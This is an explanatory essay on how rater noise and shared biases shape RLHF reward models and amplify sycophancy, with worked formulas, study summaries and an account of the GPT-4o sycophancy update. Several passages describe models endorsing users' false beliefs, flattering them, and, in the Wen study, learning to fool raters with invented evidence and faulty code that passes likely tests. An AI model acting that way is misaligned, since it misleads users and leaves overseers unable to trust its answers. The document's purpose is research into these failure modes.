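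## How rater errors and biases enter the reward and grow

Training receives the same kind of label whether a rater judged carefully, made an accidental mistake or shared a misreading with other raters. It can recover from errors in different directions, but it amplifies errors in the same direction.

### What noise and bias do to the score gap

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the correct one of two answers, which gives it a Bradley-Terry score gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Now 20% of all labels flip at random, as if some raters had clicked the wrong button. Out of 100 labels, the correct answer keeps 60 of its 75 and gains 5 of the other 25. The observed preference is 65%, and the gap falls to 0.62. In general, if a share $\eta$ of labels flips at random, a preference $p$ becomes

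$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The correct answer's lead over an even split shrinks to 60% of its original size, but that answer stays ahead for any $\eta$ below one half. Noise mainly costs money, because establishing a 65% preference takes roughly three times as many labels as establishing a 75% preference.

If a user has stated a false belief and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with it, the reward model learns a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. More labels only make the estimate of this gap more precise. Its standard error is 0.20 with 100 labels, so the reward model might miss the bias by chance, but the error falls to 0.02 with 10,000 labels.

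The policy then learns from these scores. Developers usually reward it for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the starting model. If the optimisation strength $\beta$ is high when that penalty is weak, the ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two answers by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of training and the gap is the difference in their scores. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 5, the agreeing answer's odds become $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to one, so the policy gives it about 88% of the time.

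| Optimisation strength | Correct answer, clean labels | Correct answer, 20% of labels flipped | Agreeing answer, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the policy reproduces the split among the raters. At higher strengths, it exaggerates the majority's choice, which helps when the majority is right. For example, with noisy labels and a strength of 5, the policy gives the correct answer more often than a single rater does. When the majority is wrong, the policy is wrong more often than the raters.

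Even a small bias can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk attribute a hypothetical three-point shift to strained raters. At a strength of 5, that shift would raise the validating response's share of the policy's answers from 50% to 65%.

### Which responses gain from optimisation

A real model can write far more than two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in general. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. On any such prompt, optimisation changes the share of agreeing responses by

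$$\Pr_{\beta}(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

Optimisation gives each response the weight $e^{\beta r}$. If agreeing responses have a higher average weight than the others, the covariance is positive and agreement increases. The denominator is always positive, so it affects only the size of the change. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the starting model's responses and their scores, so a developer can estimate the direction of the change before training.

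Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one. At an optimization strength of 5, agreement rises to 76%. If the model starts at 1% agreement instead, it rises to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when the model is confident of the facts, but this holds only at moderate strength. At a strength of 20, agreement would rise from 1% to 97%.

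When optimisation is weak, a simpler condition is enough. If $p$ is the starting share of agreeing responses, the change is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

Agreement therefore grows if agreeing responses have the higher mean score. In the example with 30% agreement, a strength of 0.1 raises agreement by about 0.9 percentage points.

Mean scores can mislead when optimisation is strong, because the highest-scoring responses gain the most. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreement then has the higher mean, at 1 compared with 0.5 for corrections. If the two types start with equal shares, an optimisation strength of 0.1 raises agreement to 51% of responses, but a strength of 1 cuts it to 15%. Strong optimisation can also increase flattery when corrections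 have the higher mean, if a few flattering responses score very highly, so a developer should check the top scores as well as the mean.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward without any training. The model writes $N$ responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the share of agreeing responses by

$$N\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

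where $U$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. With 64 responses, one at the 99th percentile has a weight of $0.99^{63}$, or 0.53, and one at the median has a weight of practically zero. If only 30% of all responses agree with the user, but half of those at every level within the top tenth do, best-of-64 will agree about half the time.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

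The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. They measure the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response $y_1$ over the correcting response $y_0$:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the difference in mean reward. A positive $B$ then means that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

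Counting how often the agreeing response wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine of ten mixed pairs, but in the tenth it endorses something so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the lopsided tenth pair outweighs the other nine combined.

Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that allows for prediction error. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by three percentage points on average, $B$ must exceed 0.33 to guarantee a positive reward gap. A 60% preference for agreement on every pair gives a $B$ of 0.41, which is enough. A 55% preference gives 0.20, so a gap is possible but not guaranteed.

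Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when raters wrote the prompt themselves. Nobody has tested this, but if true, it would affect a lot of data, since chatbot users who press thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions. A developer could test it by having both the prompt writers and other people rate the same responses, then comparing $B$ between the two groups.

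The proofs assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any response any score, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. They also classify every response as either agreeing or not, although a chatbot can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not meet these conditions, and that a policy that exploits flaws in the reward model may not behave as they predict.

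### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and added a tentative opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses.

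The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. When the researchers applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

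The same figure means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the remaining 30–40% may not involve sycophancy. The instructions may have changed the tone or length of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length. In one of three randomly chosen prompts in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. The list of templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count towards the 30–40%, the figure overstates how often the reward favours an error.

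The experiments support the second half of the theory, from reward to behaviour. They do not test the first half, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure $B$ among the raters whose labels trained these reward models.

### Pooling raters who want different things

Raters can also shift the reward without making any mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context". This is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

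*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose mentioning the grants slightly annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1 unit each, and benefits the other 20% by 20 units each. The average gain is 3.2 units per user. But comparisons record only which response each user preferred, so the reward model scores answers that mention the grants lower by ln 4, about 1.39. At an optimization strength of 5, a policy that started out mentioning them in half its answers would end up mentioning them in about one in a thousand.

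Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two raters prefer B to C and C to A:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
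|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won. The reward therefore depends on both the raters' preferences and which weak responses the developer happens to include.

The first three raters could also make their preferred answer, A, win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. A paid rater who sees a small share of the comparisons and does not know how others vote has little chance of doing this, but an organised group of users who press thumbs-down together might succeed.

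Pooling does less harm when raters differ only by random variation that is the same size for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward then ranks responses by their average value to the raters. In general, however, no method can recover that average from comparisons alone. Asking raters for a numeric rating of importance would help, but they can exaggerate it.

### Training on damaged labels

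Several experiments deliberately mislabel data to test how much noise training can tolerate. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The average score gap on test pairs halved at 16% wrong labels for a reward model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. In the ideal case, the gap for a 75% preference halves when 23% of labels are wrong, so these results are roughly the expected size.

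The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and it still chose the right response on more than 61% of test pairs when 30% were wrong. Wu considers this dangerous because a developer who checks only accuracy will not notice the damage. But the theory predicts stable accuracy, since randomly flipping labels shrinks the gaps without reversing them.

Swapping 30% of the labels reduced the scale of the rewards from Wu's smaller model and also raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29. A uniform loss of scale alone would do little harm, because a developer could compensate with stronger optimisation, but here that would also strengthen the preference for long answers.

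Wu also swapped labels selectively. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed the original model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped labels were on the pairs with the largest gaps. Raters are more likely to make mistakes on close calls, so a test that swaps labels at random probably understates the harm.

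To test behaviour, Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of 64 responses that a language model wrote to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of picking shrank as the damage increased and disappeared when half the labels were wrong, as expected, because the labels then contain no information. Even in that case, the damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses, which shows that a developer cannot judge a reward model by the scores it gives. Wu measured the benefit with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test could not detect mistakes in those labels.

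*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces some labels with random ones. The average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels and to 0.757 with 50%. With two options, a random label is right half the time, so 50% random labels correspond to about 25% reversed labels. The paper also tests a systematic shift in the raters' graded answers, and scores on a second benchmark stayed between 0.647 and 0.673. This fits the theory if the shift did not depend on what the responses contained. A shared error does harm when it favours a particular kind of response, such as a long or agreeable one.

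Other results suggest less tolerance for rater error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that 10% more flipped labels can cut a trained model's win rate by 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of safety labels and found that every method lost performance and that ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) was highly sensitive. These studies measured the trained policy, whereas Wu's accuracy figures describe the reward model. A developer who wants to know how much rater error is acceptable should therefore test the policy too.

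Real labels contain errors even when researchers haven't added any. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that differed from a model's, 25% of them in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in a summarisation dataset. Policies trained on the reversed labels improved more than policies trained on the originals. The raters may have been wrong in most of these cases. But if a language model also judged the improvement, the result may only reflect preferences that the two models share.

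### Correcting for noise

If a developer knows the share $\eta$ of labels that flip at random, simple algebra recovers the original preference:

$$p=\frac{p'-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

An observed 65% with 20% flips gives back 75%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build this correction into the training penalty. If $\Delta$ is the score gap in favour of the response the rater chose, their penalty is

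$$-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With no noise, $a$ is zero and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. Robust DPO, an earlier method, subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the method's formula, which divides by $1-2\eta$ and so fails when half the labels are wrong. The formula is already unstable at 45% noise, where it multiplies the penalty for each label by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the penalty for the reverse label, which magnifies sampling error.

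The same correction makes a shared bias worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer and the developer assumes 20% random noise. The formula raises the 60% to 67% and widens the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.69. At a strength of 5, the policy would agree with the user 97% of the time instead of 88%.

The new penalty also reduces the influence of dissent. If the reward model already scores the rejected response 5 points above the chosen one, an ordinary label acts on that gap with a strength of 0.99. Under the penalty of Wang and colleagues, with 20% noise, the strength is 0.02. That is appropriate for a careless click, but it also gives almost no weight to the one rater who noticed that the popular answer was false.

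Wang and colleagues prove that their method still works if the developer overestimates the noise, but the proof assumes that without noise all raters would agree on every pair. When raters really disagree, overestimating the noise makes them appear closer to consensus than they are. For example, if the true preference is 75% and the developer assumes 30% noise instead of the actual 20%, the correction produces 87.5%, and the gap is 1.95 instead of 1.10.

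The amount of noise is uncertain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at 5–20% in most real data, and Wang and colleagues put it at 20–40%. A programme can estimate its own error rate from how often its raters agree. The 73% agreement among Stiennon's researchers corresponds to errors on about 16% of items if the errors are unrelated. Wu's 50 participants matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset on only 56% of comparisons, which would mean errors on about a third by the same calculation. Some of that disagreement is probably a difference in taste, which a correction for random flips should not remove.

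Methods that let the error rate vary between items are more realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses features of each pair to estimate the probability that its label is flipped. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method beat other robust methods both when labels were flipped at random and when the flips favoured shorter responses. The second test is more relevant to a rating programme, but the researchers knew which labels they had changed and could measure success against the originals, whereas a programme whose raters all prefer long answers has no such originals to compare against.

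### Adjusting for raters, disagreement and flattery

A developer who stores rater identifiers can add a term for each rater. General severity cancels when one person compares two responses, so the useful terms concern particular features. For agreement with the user, the log-odds that rater $j$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ could be

$$r(y)-r(y')+b_j\left(A(y)-A(y')\right)$$

where $b_j$ is that rater's extra liking for agreement. Suppose three raters choose an agreeing response over an equally good correction with log-odds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The model can tell that the third rater likes agreement more than the first. It cannot tell whether the average of 0.4 is a bias or a real difference in quality, because adding 0.4 to the reward for agreement and subtracting it from every $b_j$ gives exactly the same predictions. Rater terms therefore remove individual quirks and leave the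 shared bias in the reward. Gold items about false beliefs can fix the missing value, if their answers are right.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. The range should be wide when raters disagree because of something missing from the model's input. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. This drop showed that the method could detect the difference in raters' instructions, even though the model was not given them.

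The researchers then judged responses by the low end of the range, so that a response with a serious objection against it scored badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The best model using the cautious rule did so 13% of the time. Without that rule, the new models did so 31% and 32% of the time, so the benefit came from how the researchers used the range. The best cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so the results show only how the reward models scored responses.

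Caution suits prompts where a harmful answer is much worse than an unhelpful one. But it could worsen the Pell Grant problem, because information that divides users would get a wide range of scores and lose to something bland.

The agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues aims at one bias directly. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing response. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting responses, the smallest amount that stops agreement from increasing is

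$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

When every agreeing response scores 0.41 higher, the penalty is also 0.41, whatever the strength. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time before training will still do so 30% of the time afterward.

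Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They tested neither version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal from the reward. Agreement is hard to detect reliably. The policy may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as by mentioning only the evidence for it. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

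Looking for the bias takes less work before training than after. A developer can write prompts that contain known false beliefs, pair an agreeing response with a correcting one of similar length and tone, and mix these pairs into the raters' ordinary work. If raters choose the agreeing response on 240 of 400 such pairs, or 60%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the result is strong evidence of a shared bias. Collecting several ratings per pair would let the developer estimate $B$. The developer can then change the guidelines and repeat the test before a reward model learns the preference.

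## Rater effects in the behaviour of trained models

To trace a model's behaviour to its raters, a researcher has to show that raters favoured the behaviour, that the trained model displays it, and that the ratings caused it. Published work provides good evidence for the first two points. The third is harder to show because the model may have already learned the behaviour from its pretraining text.

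### Agreement in the ratings

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the company's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model used these features to predict the raters' choices and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Six points can still matter after training, because the optimisation strength of 5 used earlier turns a 56% preference into a 77% preference.

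Some of this apparent preference for agreement may come from failing to spot the error. Sharma and colleagues also prepared persuasive answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, five crowdworkers chose between such an answer and a correction that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. It scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and above a correction without an explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions.

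Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the user's claim as well as the response. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table compares preferred responses with the rejected alternatives. The last column shows how often the more validating response was preferred, excluding ties.

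| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more validating | Equal | Less validating | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and say that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits Anthropic's data, where the gap between the "more" and "less" columns was about 15 points for valid claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the gap there was 11.5 to 14.2 points for valid claims and 23.4 for invalid moral claims, so its users rewarded agreement most where it was wrong. In Community Alignment, the gap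 for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points.

Ties also make the preference look weaker than the one a reward model would learn, because a reward model learns about agreement only from pairs in which one response agrees more than the other. A 59% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. However, the two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also have been better in some other way.

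*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with random assignment. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most readers had blamed the user, followed by an AI response that either affirmed the user or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

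The responses also changed how people saw the conflict. After a live chat with the sycophantic model, people rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who used the other model, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The chat may therefore have shifted the standard by which they judged the model's quality. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

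If people who write their own prompts reward agreement most, as has been conjectured, the preference for agreement should have been larger in the live chats than among people who read about somebody else's conflict. It was smaller, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.64. This counts only slightly against the conjecture, because the two studies differed in many other ways and the readers had to answer from the user's point of view.

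### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of ratings changing a product involved ratings from users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

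OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A modest change in reward weights can be enough to make a model agree with users more often than it corrects them. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.4 points above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs-up reward scores the agreeing answer 1 point above the correction. If thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total, the correction leads by 0.12. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.16. With an optimisation strength of 10 and answers that start out equally likely, the policy would agree with the user 23% of the time at the lower weight and 83% at the higher one. These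 numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts do not give its weights.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and no pre-release evaluation measured it. OpenAI followed the users' response over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

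The user test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it shared a source of error with the new reward. A larger test would probably have produced more precise results that still favoured the same fault. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging by a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such qualitative signals even when user tests look good, and is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

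The case suggests that the thumbs-up signal made the model more agreeable, since the signal tended to favour agreeable answers and the model became more agreeable after the update. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much of the change came from it.

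### Where sycophancy stands in 2026

In their first study, Cheng and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong. Eleven models from 2025 told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average. In more recent results, models differ too much for an average to be very informative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, because the messages are synthetic and deliberately difficult, and developers have since replaced several of the models.

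On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. In the preference data, raters also favoured validation more when the user was less open. A rater effect would produce this similarity, but a model could also learn the behaviour from ordinary human writing, where people often placate someone who won't listen.

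Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. No training took place between the two conditions, so a product team can make a model more sycophantic without changing the ratings used to train it.

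AI judges found each of three kinds of endorsement in 19% to 40% of the GPT-5.6 replies that Chi and colleagues collected. Some of these endorsements will have been justified, because people who complain about a colleague are sometimes right.

### Confident wording

Raters also reward confidence, perhaps through the same confidence heuristic that makes people trust an assertive colleague. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues asked people to mark errors in model answers that varied in assertiveness, and people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that people marked down expressions of uncertainty in preference data. The models they tested seldom volunteered any doubt,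 and when the models were told to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Jixuan Leng and colleagues attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response. Reward models tended to give the response a higher reward when the confidence score was high, whatever the response's quality. When they adjusted the reward to correct for this, two small language models became better calibrated and performed about as well as with ordinary training. This is good evidence that the reward affects how confident a model sounds, but weaker evidence about raters, because the data behind public reward models often mixes human labels with AI ones.

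Optimisation can also make a model overconfident even when the raters are unbiased. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. One reason may be that strong optimisation exaggerates the majority's choice.

All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. They give a developer a reason to test a current model's calibration but no estimate of the result.

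### Answers that persuade the rater

A model can also learn to persuade its raters that wrong answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. The trained model picked or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests an evaluator was likely to run.

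If raters approve more of a model's wrong answers but its accuracy stays the same, a developer who tracks only approval would see progress. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 55%. If training raises approval of wrong answers to 54% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 67%.

The evidence linking training to behaviour is fairly strong here, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training and knew the correct answers. It is less clear how far the result applies to a professional rating programme. Raters with an hour and a debugger would catch more faulty programs, and the study doesn't show whether a model trained on a reward based on their judgments would learn the same tricks. The persuasive misconceptions in the earlier Anthropic study are also consistent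 with the result, since Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 versions of each.

### Other sources of the same behaviour

Shapira and colleagues note that much of the evidence on whether RLHF strengthens sycophancy is observational and does not separate possible causes. Their amplification theorem shows how a bias in the ratings can grow, but not how much of a particular model's sycophancy came from that bias.

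In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pushback, sided with the user's opinion, or showed social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. On the opinion test, a score of 50% is neutral. Fine-tuning here means training on example answers, before any preference labels are used.

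| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Giving up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving up a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
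| Siding with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Siding with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was from 81.8% to 93.5%, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came after preference training, in a stage that uses rewards a program can check. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role in sycophancy.

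The results do not rule out an effect from human raters, however. Frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Preference training in such recipes can also involve little human input. Tülu 3's developers, for example, had an AI judge choose between most of the responses. The study is therefore better evidence about these training recipes than about the effects of human labels.

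To see what the models learned from the training data, the researchers also found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were from fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Still, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference labels favoured sycophancy even where the final behaviour barely changed.

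Pretraining text probably explains some kinds of sycophancy better than others. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared models' answers to personal questions with people's. Models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time and people 60%. Emotional validation appeared in 76% of the models' answers and 22% of the human ones. A model could learn to accept the user's framing from human advice, and Yang and colleagues found this habit already established before fine-tuning. The frequent validation is harder to explain that way, and it rose sharply during fine-tuning.

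AI-written feedback can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Although nobody mentioned sycophancy, the rubric for supportiveness penalised responses that challenged the user's position. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of judge and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge.

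The difference had the same sign for all 20 values, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, and it grew steadily during training. But the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and a random set of 20 gave effects in both directions. Emphasising the values added only two percentage points compared with the neutral judge. The experiment shows that AI feedback can cause sycophancy without any bias among human raters, but not that this is common.

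The optimisation method also matters. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a related model, that behaviour became less common. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the method may not explain the whole difference, but the reward model did not determine the result by itself.

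### Separating the causes

The paired-rubric experiment could be adapted to test human raters. A developer would collect two sets of labels for the same pairs of responses, one under the ordinary guidelines and one under guidelines that differ on a single point. It would then train one copy of the same model on each set, keeping every other setting identical. Any consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the labels.

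To compare the effects of raters and fine-tuning, the developer can train four copies of the model. Two start from example answers that people wrote and two from examples that a chatbot wrote, and within each pair, one copy gets each set of labels. If sycophancy varies with the labels, the raters are responsible for at least part of it. If it varies with the example answers, rewriting the rating guidelines will do little to reduce it. If all four copies become equally sycophantic, the cause is something they share, such as the pretraining text or the optimisation method. Retraining one copy with a different optimisation method would then help to distinguish between those two causes.

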